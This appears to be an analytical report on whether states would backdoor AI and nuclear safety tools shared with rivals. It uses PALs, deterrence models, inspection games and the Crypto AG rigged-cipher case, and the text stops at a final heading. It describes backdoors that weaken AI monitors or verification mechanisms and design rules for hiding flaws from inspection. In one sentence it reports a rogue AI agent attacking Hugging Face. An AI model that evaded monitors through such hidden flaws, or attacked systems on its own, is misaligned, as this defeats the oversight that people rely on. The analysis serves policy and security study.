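# Does fear of discovery deter states from backdooring the safety tools they share?

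## Shared safety tools and backdoors

A safety tool is a device, program or method meant to prevent accidents, unauthorised use or loss of control in weapons or AI systems. Examples include coded locks on nuclear warheads and the test programs that engineers run on an AI model before anyone relies on it. States build most of these tools for themselves, but occasionally one state (the supplier) offers a tool to another (the recipient), which is sometimes a rival. The tool may well make the rival's forces safer, but the supplier would also gladly have a way into those forces. A backdoor is a hidden way in that the supplier builds into the tool on purpose.

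### The lock that Washington described to Moscow

The usual example of a state sharing a safety tool with a rival is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered PALs in June 1962 for American warheads stationed with NATO allies in Europe, where a rogue officer or a thief might otherwise have got hold of a working bomb.

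The United States had reason to want such locks on Soviet weapons too. A Soviet warhead launched by accident, or by an officer acting alone, would have done the same damage as one launched on orders, and the United States might have retaliated before learning that the launch was unintended. Deterrence works by threatening a government with punishment, so it does little to prevent a launch the government never chose. A lock on Soviet weapons helped prevent such launches, with little downside for the United States, since the Soviet leadership could launch on purpose with or without it.

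In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Americans also explained them at a Pugwash conference, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control, and in private talks with Soviet counterparts that ran into 1963. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say the exchange succeeded because both governments could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

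The Americans passed on only a concept. They sent no lock, circuit or code, and Soviet engineers who liked the idea had to build it from Soviet parts, so there was nothing to backdoor. An American could in principle have described a bad lock, but Soviet engineers would have judged the description for themselves. The best-known case of rivals sharing safety technology is therefore good evidence that a state may want its enemy's weapons to be safe, but almost no evidence about whether it would backdoor a physical tool it handed over.

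### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden feature, put in on purpose, that gives the supplier access or control the recipient has not agreed to.

The words "on purpose" exclude accidental bugs. A programmer's mistake can leave a system as open to intruders as a planted flaw can, and a supplier that notices the mistake after delivery may keep quiet and exploit it. That would be a hostile act, even though the flaw was accidental. Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two kinds of flaw apart, because a supplier confronted with a planted one can always call it a mistake.

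Agreed access is not a backdoor either, however much it reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, member states let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, carrying certified sensors whose resolution is fixed in advance. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. The treaty allows a camera to photograph a missile base at the permitted resolution, but a sharper camera hidden in the same housing would be a backdoor.

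Visits and talks also reveal information. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors who visit a data centre to check a claim about its computers could learn a good deal about the installed hardware and its vulnerabilities. Former US officials told Chow (2026), for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and weak points. A host can limit what it reveals by choosing which rooms to open and which questions to answer, but it has no such control over a feature it does not know about.

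Backdoors differ in what they do to the recipient, and three kinds matter here.

A collection backdoor gathers intelligence and leaves the tool's safety function working. Suppose a supplier provides software that tests a military image-recognition model for errors before deployment. The software finds the errors and also sends the results to the supplier. The recipient's model improves, but the supplier learns which images the model used to misclassify and perhaps which ones it still does.

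A disabling backdoor, often called a kill switch, lets the supplier switch off the recipient's system. Tools designed to stop other systems are an obvious place to hide one. For example, a monitor for a fleet of autonomous drones must be able to halt them when they behave strangely, and a hidden command could let the supplier halt them too. American permissive action links (PALs), which guard against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, raised fears in both Pakistan and China that they contained hidden features.

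A weakening backdoor makes the tool worse at its safety function. For example, the designers of a program that monitors a military AI agent for misbehaviour could make the program overlook one class of misbehaviour, so that the recipient trusts an agent it should have stopped.

A supplier that sincerely wants its rival's systems to be safe has a reason not to weaken them. That wish is much less of an obstacle to spying through the tool, because the supplier can collect intelligence while still making the rival safer. A disabling backdoor falls between these cases, since the tool may protect the recipient for years until the supplier uses the hidden command or someone else discovers it. A supplier's good motives are therefore weak evidence that its tool has no backdoor.

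### From nuclear locks to AI

The PAL has become an analogy in discussions of AI. Jason Matheny, who directed the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA and later became president of the think tank RAND, called for a PAL for AI, a means of control that the United States would want its competitors to have as well. He also served on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its 2021 final report, the commission recommended that the United States discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and China and help develop international standards for testing and using AI-enabled weapons.

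RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes the same case for sharing that applied in 1962, that the United States may want to keep a competitor safer in its own interest. The commentary also describes a limit to the analogy, since AI safety techniques often improve a system as well as restrain it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can instil whatever values the raters hold. A test of how well a model conducts cyberattacks could help someone train a model to conduct them. Better safety controls may also encourage countries to take more risks. American officials held back from sharing PALs with Pakistan partly because they feared that firmer control would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

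RAND sees some truth in the argument that Chinese researchers will find most of these techniques anyway, but holds that a lead of even a few months could matter. It concludes that Washington may do better to stick to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. These concerns are all about the supplier giving away too much. RAND does not discuss the recipient's concern that shared tools might contain backdoors.

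It does come up in the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, which sorts the risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety into four categories:

- The work may push forward the capabilities of AI everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It may help the rival more than it helps oneself.
- It may expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, as when a study of AI-driven cyberattacks requires detailed knowledge of a country's own infrastructure.
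- It may give a partner opportunities to do deliberate harm, for instance by inserting backdoors into systems that the collaboration lets it reach.

The opportunity for a backdoor depends on what the partners share. Written protocols and codes of good practice involve no direct contact with anyone's AI systems. Bucknall and colleagues see no opportunity for directly harmful action in drafting them, though they warn that states and companies bend international standards to their own advantage. This is close to the position of the PAL in 1962. Shared infrastructure is different because a backdoor can be hidden inside software or hardware. Bucknall and colleagues name two existing platforms for testing AI models, the UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which an international network of AI safety institutes used in a joint pilot exercise. The exercise shows that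 test software is shared across borders, but only among friendly governments, since China was not a founding member of the network.

Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification mechanisms, meaning technical procedures for confirming claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, to be among the more suitable areas for rivals to work on together. Both sides are more likely to trust a mechanism they helped to build. But joint development would also let one side insert a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that allows it to feign compliance when the other side applies the mechanism to it. This is a weakening backdoor in the terms used above, but the saboteur uses it to cheat and leaves the other side's systems untouched. The argument that weakening a tool would defeat the supplier's purpose does not apply here, because the supplier can benefit without wanting an accident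 in the rival's forces. They expect the difficulty of hiding such a flaw to vary greatly from one mechanism to another, and suggest open development as a safeguard.

### Where US-China talks stand

Official contact between the US and China, the two leading AI powers, has so far produced much more discussion than technology. AI was on the agenda when their leaders met in 2023, and the two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026.

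The plan nearly collapsed over the summer. US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the output of a model from the American company Anthropic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. One analyst quoted by CTV News thought that Chinese retaliation could cause both the AI talks and the presidents' next meeting to be called off.

The meeting went ahead, and in late September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that the announcement gave no date for opening the channel and left unclear which incidents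 would justify using it and what each side would disclose (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

The outside experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents at most, not to exchange technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

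Bessent came closest to discussing safety tools in a speech on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that means describing how to test, it resembles the PAL exchange, because each side would learn the other's methods and write its own software. If they exchanged the test programs themselves, the recipient would have software to inspect for backdoors.

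Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no further details.

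It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange, but coverage of the trip describes no separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, although China did publicize talks under another new US-China body, the Board of Trade. The board's agriculture working group held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

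None of these accounts mentions a safety tool passing from one government to the other. The closest case involved a private company. When a rogue OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, the company used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to contain the attack because the safety restrictions on closed American models got in the way. CTV News reported this in the same story as the sanctions threats. Hugging Face chose the model in an emergency, and no state supplied it for the purpose.

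A government that offered a rival a working tool would be doing something the Americans of 1962 never did, and the rival would have to decide whether to install it. Much depends on discovery, meaning that the recipient or the public obtains convincing evidence, not just suspicion, of a backdoor and of who put it there. Does the prospect of discovery deter the supplier from hiding a backdoor? If so, can the recipient take any reassurance from that, when it sees neither the supplier's calculations nor everything inside the tool?

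## The argument that discovery would cost too much

A supplier that hides a backdoor in a safety tool benefits only while the backdoor stays hidden. Discovery ends the benefit and leaves the supplier facing an angry rival, along with any other state that uses its tools. One argument holds that no sensible government would take that risk, so a recipient can install the tool with little fear. It has four premises:

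1. Someone would probably discover the backdoor.
2. Discovery would cost the supplier more than the backdoor had earned.
3. The people who decide whether to plant the backdoor bear that cost and weigh it.
4. The backdoor would earn little in any case, because the supplier itself wants the tool to work.

Parts of the argument appear in writing on arms control and AI cooperation. For example, Bucknall and colleagues explain why a state may want its rival's weapons to be safe and how partners could make hidden flaws easier to find. They do not claim that fear of discovery would stop a supplier from planting such a flaw.

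On this argument, a backdoor is likely to be discovered because the tool goes to a rival whose engineers have good reason to distrust it. They can keep a copy for decades and examine it with methods that did not exist when the supplier built it. Anyone who designed, approved or used the backdoor could also reveal it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and offering bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and both would make discovery even more likely.

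A supplier whose backdoor is discovered loses much more than its access. A rival that finds a backdoor in one tool will doubt every other tool from the same supplier, so it may strip out clean ones too and refuse whatever the supplier offers next. That would leave the rival's weapons less safe, which is the outcome the supplier wanted to avoid. The supplier's allies and customers would also start searching their own equipment.

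Giving a safety tool to a rival is unusual enough that the head of government would probably have to approve it. An intelligence agency that wanted to add a backdoor would then need the consent of someone who is also responsible for relations with the rival.

The claim that the gain is small is strongest for a weakening backdoor. It needs different support for a collection backdoor, which leaves the tool working. A major power already watches its rival's forces with satellites, intercepted messages and human sources, so a collection backdoor is useful only for what it adds to these. It may add little about a missile base, which a satellite can photograph, but a great deal about the inner workings of a military AI system, which can be examined with a testing tool but not from a satellite.

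A strong premise in this argument can compensate for a weak one. A small chance of discovery may deter a supplier if discovery would do it enormous harm, and moderate harm may be enough if the supplier would gain very little from the backdoor. Working out how far one factor offsets another takes some arithmetic.

### When a backdoor pays

Suppose a hidden backdoor gives the supplier a yearly benefit B beyond what a clean tool would bring. The yearly rate of discovery is h, so h = 2% means roughly a 2% chance of discovery in each year that the backdoor is still hidden. Discovery ends the benefit and causes the supplier a one-time loss C. The supplier also discounts the future at a yearly rate r, so it values a benefit next year somewhat less than the same benefit today.

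The chance that the backdoor is still hidden after t years is e^(−ht). In a short stretch of time dt at that point, the supplier gains B × dt and runs a risk h × dt of paying C, for an expected net gain of (B − hC) × dt. Discounting multiplies this by e^(−rt). Adding up all future moments gives the backdoor's present value:

(B − hC) / (r + h)

The denominator is always positive, so the fraction has the same sign as the numerator. Planting a backdoor is therefore worthwhile when B is greater than hC, that is, when the yearly benefit exceeds the yearly chance of discovery times the loss discovery would cause.

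The cost C is the sum of an immediate loss R, which includes expelled diplomats, cancelled contracts and retaliation, and the value of the cooperation that ends. If cooperation with the recipient was worth s a year and would otherwise have continued indefinitely, its present value at discount rate r is s/r, so C = R + s/r.

In an invented example, a backdoor is worth 10 units a year to the supplier. Discovery would cause an immediate loss of 50 and end cooperation worth 5 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the lost cooperation is worth 5/0.05 = 100, so the total loss, C, is 150. Fear of discovery deters the supplier only if h, the annual chance of discovery, exceeds 10/150, or about 6.7%. At that rate, the backdoor would have a roughly even chance of going undiscovered for ten years.

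Now suppose the true rate is 2%. The expected yearly loss is 2% of 150, or 3, against a benefit of 10. The present value of planting the backdoor is (10 − 3)/0.07 = 100, so the supplier gains from it, even though the chance of discovery within 30 years is about 45%.

The discount rate matters a great deal. The table changes only how much the supplier cares about the future and keeps the other invented numbers the same.

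| Discount rate | Value of lost cooperation | Total cost of discovery | Discovery rate needed to deter | Average time to discovery at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 200 | 250 | 4% a year | 25 years |
| 5% | 100 | 150 | 6.7% a year | 15 years |
| 20% | 25 | 75 | 13.3% a year | 7.5 years |

A patient supplier is easier to deter because it values the years of cooperation it would lose more highly. If there is no cooperation to lose (s = 0), the supplier loses 50 from discovery at every discount rate, so patience does not make it easier to deter. Deterrence then requires a discovery rate above 20% a year.

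This is a problem for the argument because it is meant to reassure rivals, whose cooperation is often limited and may end for other reasons. Suppose the supplier discounts future benefits at 5% a year but also expects a 15% chance each year that a sanctions dispute or a change of leadership will end the cooperation. Future cooperation is then worth 5/(0.05 + 0.15) = 25, as little as it is to the supplier in the bottom row. Even a government that cares about the long term can have little to lose if it doubts the cooperation will last.

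The model treats the discovery rate as constant, although a backdoor may be easiest to find in the first months, when the recipient's engineers take the tool apart, or much later, when a former official reveals it. It also assumes that the benefit arrives evenly, which suits a backdoor that collects intelligence better than a disabling one that the supplier might use once in a war. And it lacks the terms for accidents and war that safety tools need. Even so, the model is enough to test a common form of the argument.

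### Why "it will come out eventually" is not enough

In the model, a backdoor can be worth planting even though any discovery rate above zero makes eventual discovery certain. This counters the common argument that planting is irrational because secrets of this kind always come out. At 2% a year, the chance of discovery is about 45% after 30 years and 86% after a century. The backdoor in the example was still worth 100 units to the supplier, because the benefits start at once and the loss comes, on average, 50 years later.

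A backdoor can be worthwhile even if the supplier knows exactly when the recipient will find it. Suppose that happens 30 years after delivery. At a discount rate of 5%, 30 years of benefits are worth about 155 today, and the loss from discovery is only about 33. The supplier would gain overall unless it expected discovery within about 11 years. Backdoors can last longer than that. The CIA and West German intelligence read foreign governments' messages for decades through rigged cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG.

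Specialists in nuclear inspections have reached the same condition in a different way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it aims to deter them "by the risk of early detection". In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) study how early detection must be. In one of their models, a state that breaks the rules gains an amount d for each unit of time before detection and loses b when it is detected, which is certain to happen eventually. The state complies only if the expected time to detection is shorter than b/d.

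For the backdoor, b/d = C/B = 150/10 = 15 years. A discovery rate of 6.7% a year gives an average wait of about 15 years, so the two conditions agree. Avenhaus and Krieger assume in their model that detection is certain, and deterrence can still fail.

The argument would be stronger if discovery, whenever it came, caused a loss far larger than everything the state had gained from the backdoor. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to show either that discovery would come soon or that the loss would be very large.

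### After detection

Around 1960, the debate over a nuclear test ban centred on whether instruments and inspectors could detect a secret explosion. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. He developed the point in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "After Detection—What?", writing that a government tempted to cheat will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

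Iklé looked at four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further and punish.

According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé thought world opinion was powerless, partly because people forget so quickly. He also doubted that the injured country would keep up political and economic sanctions, since its long-term policies might matter more to it than punishing a past violation.

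In the backdoor example, a short memory would hurt the recipient by weakening deterrence. The supplier's loss of 150 assumed that cooperation ended for good. If the recipient resumed cooperation after five years, the supplier would lose about 22 units of it instead of 100, and its total loss would fall to about 72. The discovery rate needed to deter the supplier would then rise from 6.7% to about 14% a year. The recipient might well want to resume, because it benefits from cooperation too.

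Merely restoring the earlier situation deters even less. Iklé described the cheater's view of this response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheater gains if nobody notices, and otherwise ends up roughly where it would have been had it complied. A supplier faces the same two outcomes if a recipient that finds a backdoor only removes the tool. The supplier loses future access but keeps everything it has already learned. If it has no further penalty to fear, it stands to gain from planting a backdoor, whatever the chance of discovery.

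Iklé put more faith in punishment, though he saw that it would also hurt the country that imposed it. That country would have to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and accepting a sharper military competition, and potential violators would have to believe beforehand that it would do so. A recipient faces a similar problem, because punishing the supplier may mean giving up tools that prevent accidents in its own forces and leaving talks that it wanted. A supplier that expects the recipient to back down will estimate a low value for C.

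Later cases give Iklé's pessimism some support. *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It argues that exposure did nothing to deter Soviet cheating. Moscow did, however, admit the violation in 1989 and agree to dismantle the radar. The paper's other example is a Russian cruise missile that broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The Obama and Trump administrations both told Moscow they knew about it. Russia denied the charge, accused the United States of violations and kept deploying the missile until Washington left the treaty in 2019. Losing the treaty would have been little punishment if Russia no longer valued it.

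These cases are weaker evidence about backdoors than they appear. Discovery hurts the owner of a backdoor more than it hurts a state with an illegal missile, because a backdoor loses most of its value once the recipient knows where it is, while a missile still works after the other side has photographed it. The cases are also a biased sample, because when fear of exposure deters a government, there is no violation for a think tank to write about. They do show that the harm from exposure alone is sometimes too small to change a state's behaviour.

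### The recipient as inspector

So far the discovery rate has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on how hard the recipient looks. This is a problem for the argument, because a recipient that found it convincing would stop paying engineers to search the tool. Discovery would then become less likely, and planting a backdoor might become worthwhile again.

Game theorists study such problems as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is obeying a rule it would gain from breaking. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s.

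This simple version again uses invented numbers. The supplier gains 50 over the lifetime of an undetected backdoor and loses 150 if the backdoor is detected. The recipient loses 2 by inspecting the tool. Inspection always reveals a backdoor if there is one, and in that case saves the recipient 20. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

Neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the supplier never planted backdoors, the recipient would stop inspecting to save money, and the supplier would then plant one every time. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own behaviour, both choose at random. The recipient inspects with a probability of 25%, so a supplier that plants a backdoor has a 75% chance of gaining 50 and a 25% chance of losing 150, for an expected gain of zero. The supplier plants one with a probability of 10%, so the expected benefit of inspecting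 is 2 (10% of 20), which equals its cost.

If the penalty for discovery triples to 450, the recipient needs to inspect only 10% of the time to keep the supplier in check. The supplier still plants a backdoor 10% of the time, because that rate depends on the recipient's losses and gains, not the supplier's. Since the recipient responds to a higher penalty by inspecting less, the size of the penalty is not a reason to trust the tool.

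The result changes if the recipient can commit in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on Melvin Dresher's 1962 model to examine inspections spread over time. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the other party can see when the inspector uses one.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The violator gains 1 if it gets away with a violation and loses 1 if caught. Von Stengel's formulas give a one-in-three chance that the inspector checks the first period, and the same chance that the violator acts in that period. Checking early leaves the second period unguarded, but waiting risks missing a violation in the first. On average the violator gains a third of a unit.

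An inspector does better if it can commit to its random schedule when a detected violation hurts both sides, as a discovered backdoor would. Von Stengel shows that the other party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Under that schedule, a violation would gain it nothing on average, and would bring it a loss if inspections were slightly more likely. Michael Maschler introduced this idea, known as inspector leadership, in the 1960s.

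A recipient could apply this argument by publicly funding a permanent team to examine the tool at random times. Examining the tool only on delivery would have much less effect, particularly if the supplier sends software updates, because the supplier could put the backdoor in a later update.

Deterrence also depends on how reliably inspections catch violations. Avenhaus and Krieger model a year in which an inspector can make one check, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, before a final check at the end of the year that catches everything. The inspector's best plan is to choose among the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violator who times the violation as well as possible can then expect to be detected after 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. If the check during the year misses half of all violations, the expected time to detection rises to eight months.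 A would-be violator for whom the penalty for detection equals six months' gains would obey the rules in the first case and break them in the second.

A final check that catches everything makes sense for nuclear material, because inspectors can count and weigh it. Software has no equivalent check, so a recipient can examine a program every year and still be unable to name a date by which it would certainly have found a backdoor.

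Avenhaus and Krieger add that in many applications analysts can estimate the gains and losses only very roughly, or not at all. The two governments may also estimate them differently. *Deterrence and Perception* observes that deterrence can fail when two sides disagree about the costs one can inflict on the other, or about how likely it is to inflict them. Suppose the true discovery rate in the first example is 10% a year, well above the 6.7% needed for deterrence, but the supplier trusts its engineers and believes the rate is 2%, so it plants the backdoor. The recipient then has about a 63% chance of finding it within ten years, but the supplier has access until then.

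## How hidden backdoors come to light

The Crypto AG case tests the claim that someone would probably discover a backdoor. The Swiss company made cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and its rigged machines served the CIA and West German intelligence.

This backdoor lasted a long time, which suggests that backdoors are not easy to discover. Hundreds of people worked at the company, and dozens of governments used its machines and could take them apart. Yet conclusive evidence did not reach the public until 2020, half a century after the agencies bought the company.

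Much of the story comes from a classified CIA history and a parallel account by Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the Post's investigation. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, written by two specialists who advised the reporters, draws on the same papers. The agencies were describing their own success, so their claims about its value deserve some caution.

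### From an understanding to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, Crypto's founder, made his fortune in the Second World War from the M-209, a portable cipher machine. American factories built about 140,000 of them. He then designed a much stronger machine, the CX-52, and American codebreakers feared it would stop them from reading the messages of the many countries that bought from him.

Over dinner in Washington in 1951, Hagelin reached an understanding with William Friedman, a leading American cryptologist and an old friend. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved and older, weaker ones to everyone else, and would receive up to $700,000 for lost sales. Crypto Museum notes that nobody put the deal in writing and that American officials at first rejected Friedman's proposals, but Hagelin acted as though they had agreed. The CIA signed a written licensing agreement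 with him in 1960. According to ScienceBlogs, buyers could not tell the weaker C-52 from the stronger CX-52 by its appearance.

Until the mid-1960s, the Americans had mainly kept good machines away from certain customers. They went further when Crypto had to switch from gears to electronic circuits and lacked the expertise to do so. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the United States, designed the inner workings of Crypto's first electronic machine, the H-460. One of its analysts, Peter Jenks, had worked out how to make a circuit's output look random while leaving it open to attack.

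In June 1970 the CIA and the BND secretly bought the company, each taking half. The Post puts the price at about $5.75 million, while Crypto Museum puts it at 25 million Swiss francs, or roughly $7 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates. Only one member of the new board knew the CIA was involved.

Crypto sold equipment to more than 120 countries, according to the Post, though *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts the number at over sixty. The customers included Iran, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China, the two rivals whose messages the United States most wanted to read, were protected only because they suspected the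 company's ties to the West and never bought its machines.

### How the rigged machines worked

An electronic cipher machine of this period turned a short key into a long stream of bits that looked random. It added each bit of the stream to a bit of the message, using the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. The receiver's machine produced the same stream from the same key and added it to the encrypted message, which cancelled out the stream and left the original message.

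The scrambling fails if the stream repeats too soon. If it starts again after p bits, an eavesdropper can shift a copy of the scrambled message by p places and add it to the unshifted message. The stream cancels out, leaving two stretches of ordinary text added to each other. Because language is predictable, a skilled analyst can often separate them.

The circuit that generated the stream was a shift register, which holds a row of bits. At each step it outputs one bit, moves the others along and fills the empty place with the sum of bits from certain positions. The choice of positions determines how soon the stream repeats. In a four-bit register, adding the two oldest bits gives a stream that repeats after 15 steps, while adding all four gives one that repeats after only 5. Real machines used longer registers and combined them in complicated ways, but the designer's choices mattered just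 as much. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) concluded that the early electronic machines' streams repeated too soon.

A backdoor of this kind needs no secret transmitter or extra chip, so someone who opened the machine would find an ordinary circuit working as designed. Crypto Museum names one exception, a voice encryptor that hid its key in the signal at the start of each transmission. The other machines still kept out less capable eavesdroppers, but the rigging could cut the time the NSA needed to decrypt a message from months to seconds. Because it collected intelligence by weakening the machines' encryption, it was both a collection backdoor and a weakening one.

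The BND history records two rules for designing the rigged algorithms. Standard statistical tests should not reveal the weakness. If someone found it anyway, it should pass for an engineer's or a user's error, so the agencies had an excuse ready before they shipped the machines.

### What the customers noticed

Customers began finding weaknesses within a few years of the purchase. Crypto Museum describes several cases:

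| Date | Customer | Equipment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Austria and Yugoslavia | Bulk encryptor | A Crypto engineer, Peter Frutiger, repaired the algorithm |
| 1976 | Italy and Egypt | H-460 | Crypto fitted new algorithms that the NSA could still read |
| By late 1976 | Syria | Voice encryptor | Frutiger installed a secure algorithm, and the NSA lost access |
| 1978 | Egypt | Teleprinter encryptor | The NSA supplied a stronger algorithm that it could still break |
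| June 1979 | Argentine Navy | HC-500 series | Crypto offered another NSA replacement, which Argentina accepted |

These customers had good evidence of a weakness, but a weakness can be an honest mistake, and a company that promptly replaces a faulty algorithm looks trustworthy. The Argentine Navy even asked Crypto not to warn neighbouring countries that used the same machines, because it wanted to read their messages.

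Argentina had more reason for suspicion after the 1982 Falklands War, when it concluded that its Crypto equipment had exposed secret messages. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the CIA and BND had recruited to design its rigged algorithms. Widman told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an outdated voice scrambler, but their main Crypto machines were unbreakable. They believed him and kept buying. Argentina knew its communications had been insecure but could not tell which machine was the source of the leak, let alone whether someone had rigged it.

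Iran's suspicions grew in 1986. After a bomb killed American soldiers at a Berlin disco, President Reagan announced that the United States had precise evidence of Libya's orders to its East Berlin embassy. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines. It questioned Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who often visited Tehran, but kept using the equipment.

Iran arrested Bühler in March 1992 and held him for about nine months, until the BND secretly paid $1 million for his release. The sources disagree about why Iran arrested him. The Post says Iran was finally acting on its suspicions about the machines. Crypto Museum says the charges concerned spying, bribery, illegal contacts and alcohol, and that the CIA later thought Iran had wanted to use him to secure the release of an Iranian held in Switzerland. Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG* nevertheless reports that interrogators asked Bühler about backdoors.

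He knew nothing about the rigging, so he could not have told them much. Iran was left with only a suspicion and resumed buying "almost immediately", according to the CIA history.

Bühler's arrest did more damage in Switzerland. He came home convinced that the Iranians knew more about his employer, Crypto, than he did. After the company fired him in 1993, he spoke to other former employees and to journalists. In March 1994 he claimed on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company. The chief executive denied the claim on air, though he knew that much of it was true.

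In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that an NSA cryptographer had attended a meeting with Crypto staff in 1975, and cited minutes that named her. Crypto called the story "pure invention". During these years at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts with the company, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Argentina had not done so after two discoveries of its own, but was persuaded by the press reports.

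Changing suppliers did not guarantee security either. Egypt turned to an Austrian company, Mils Electronic, which was also under the BND's control, though Crypto Museum doubts that all of Mils's products were affected. When Chile threatened to buy from an American competitor, Widman replied that the competitor would not get an export licence, knowing that the NSA could block one. A government that suspected Crypto had to find a supplier it trusted more or build its own machines, as Iraq increasingly did.

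### Publication and the Swiss inquiry

The CIA sold off Crypto's assets in 2018. By then good encryption was widely available as software, and the company had long depended on American money to stay in business. The Post, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published their findings in February 2020, and the GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, opened an inquiry within days.

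*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the GPDel committee's report, confirms that the CIA history is authentic. It also finds that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto and that the company exported weak machines. The service began collecting the technical details so that it could read the messages too, and later did so with American consent. The committee concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for the company's actions.

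Hardly anyone in the Swiss government knew about the Crypto AG arrangement. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates and summarises the findings, the Swiss intelligence service confined the secret to its successive heads and at most two other employees. Swiss federal police investigated Crypto in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it, although the intelligence service could have told them. The Local (2020) reported that, according to parliament, the government as a whole learned of the arrangement only in late 2019.

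The consequences in Switzerland fell largely on people who had not run the operation. The Swiss government suspended the general export licence of Crypto International, a new company that had bought the brand and the foreign business in 2018. Its owner said he had not known about the CIA's role. In July 2020 the company prepared to dismiss 83 of its 85 employees. The GPDel found no legal justification for the suspension.

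The new owner had heard the allegations against Crypto before buying it but dismissed them as rumours. He told the Post he was reassured by the company's many government customers, which he assumed had tested its products thoroughly. Those customers may well have made the same assumption about one another.

### Suspicion, proof and attribution

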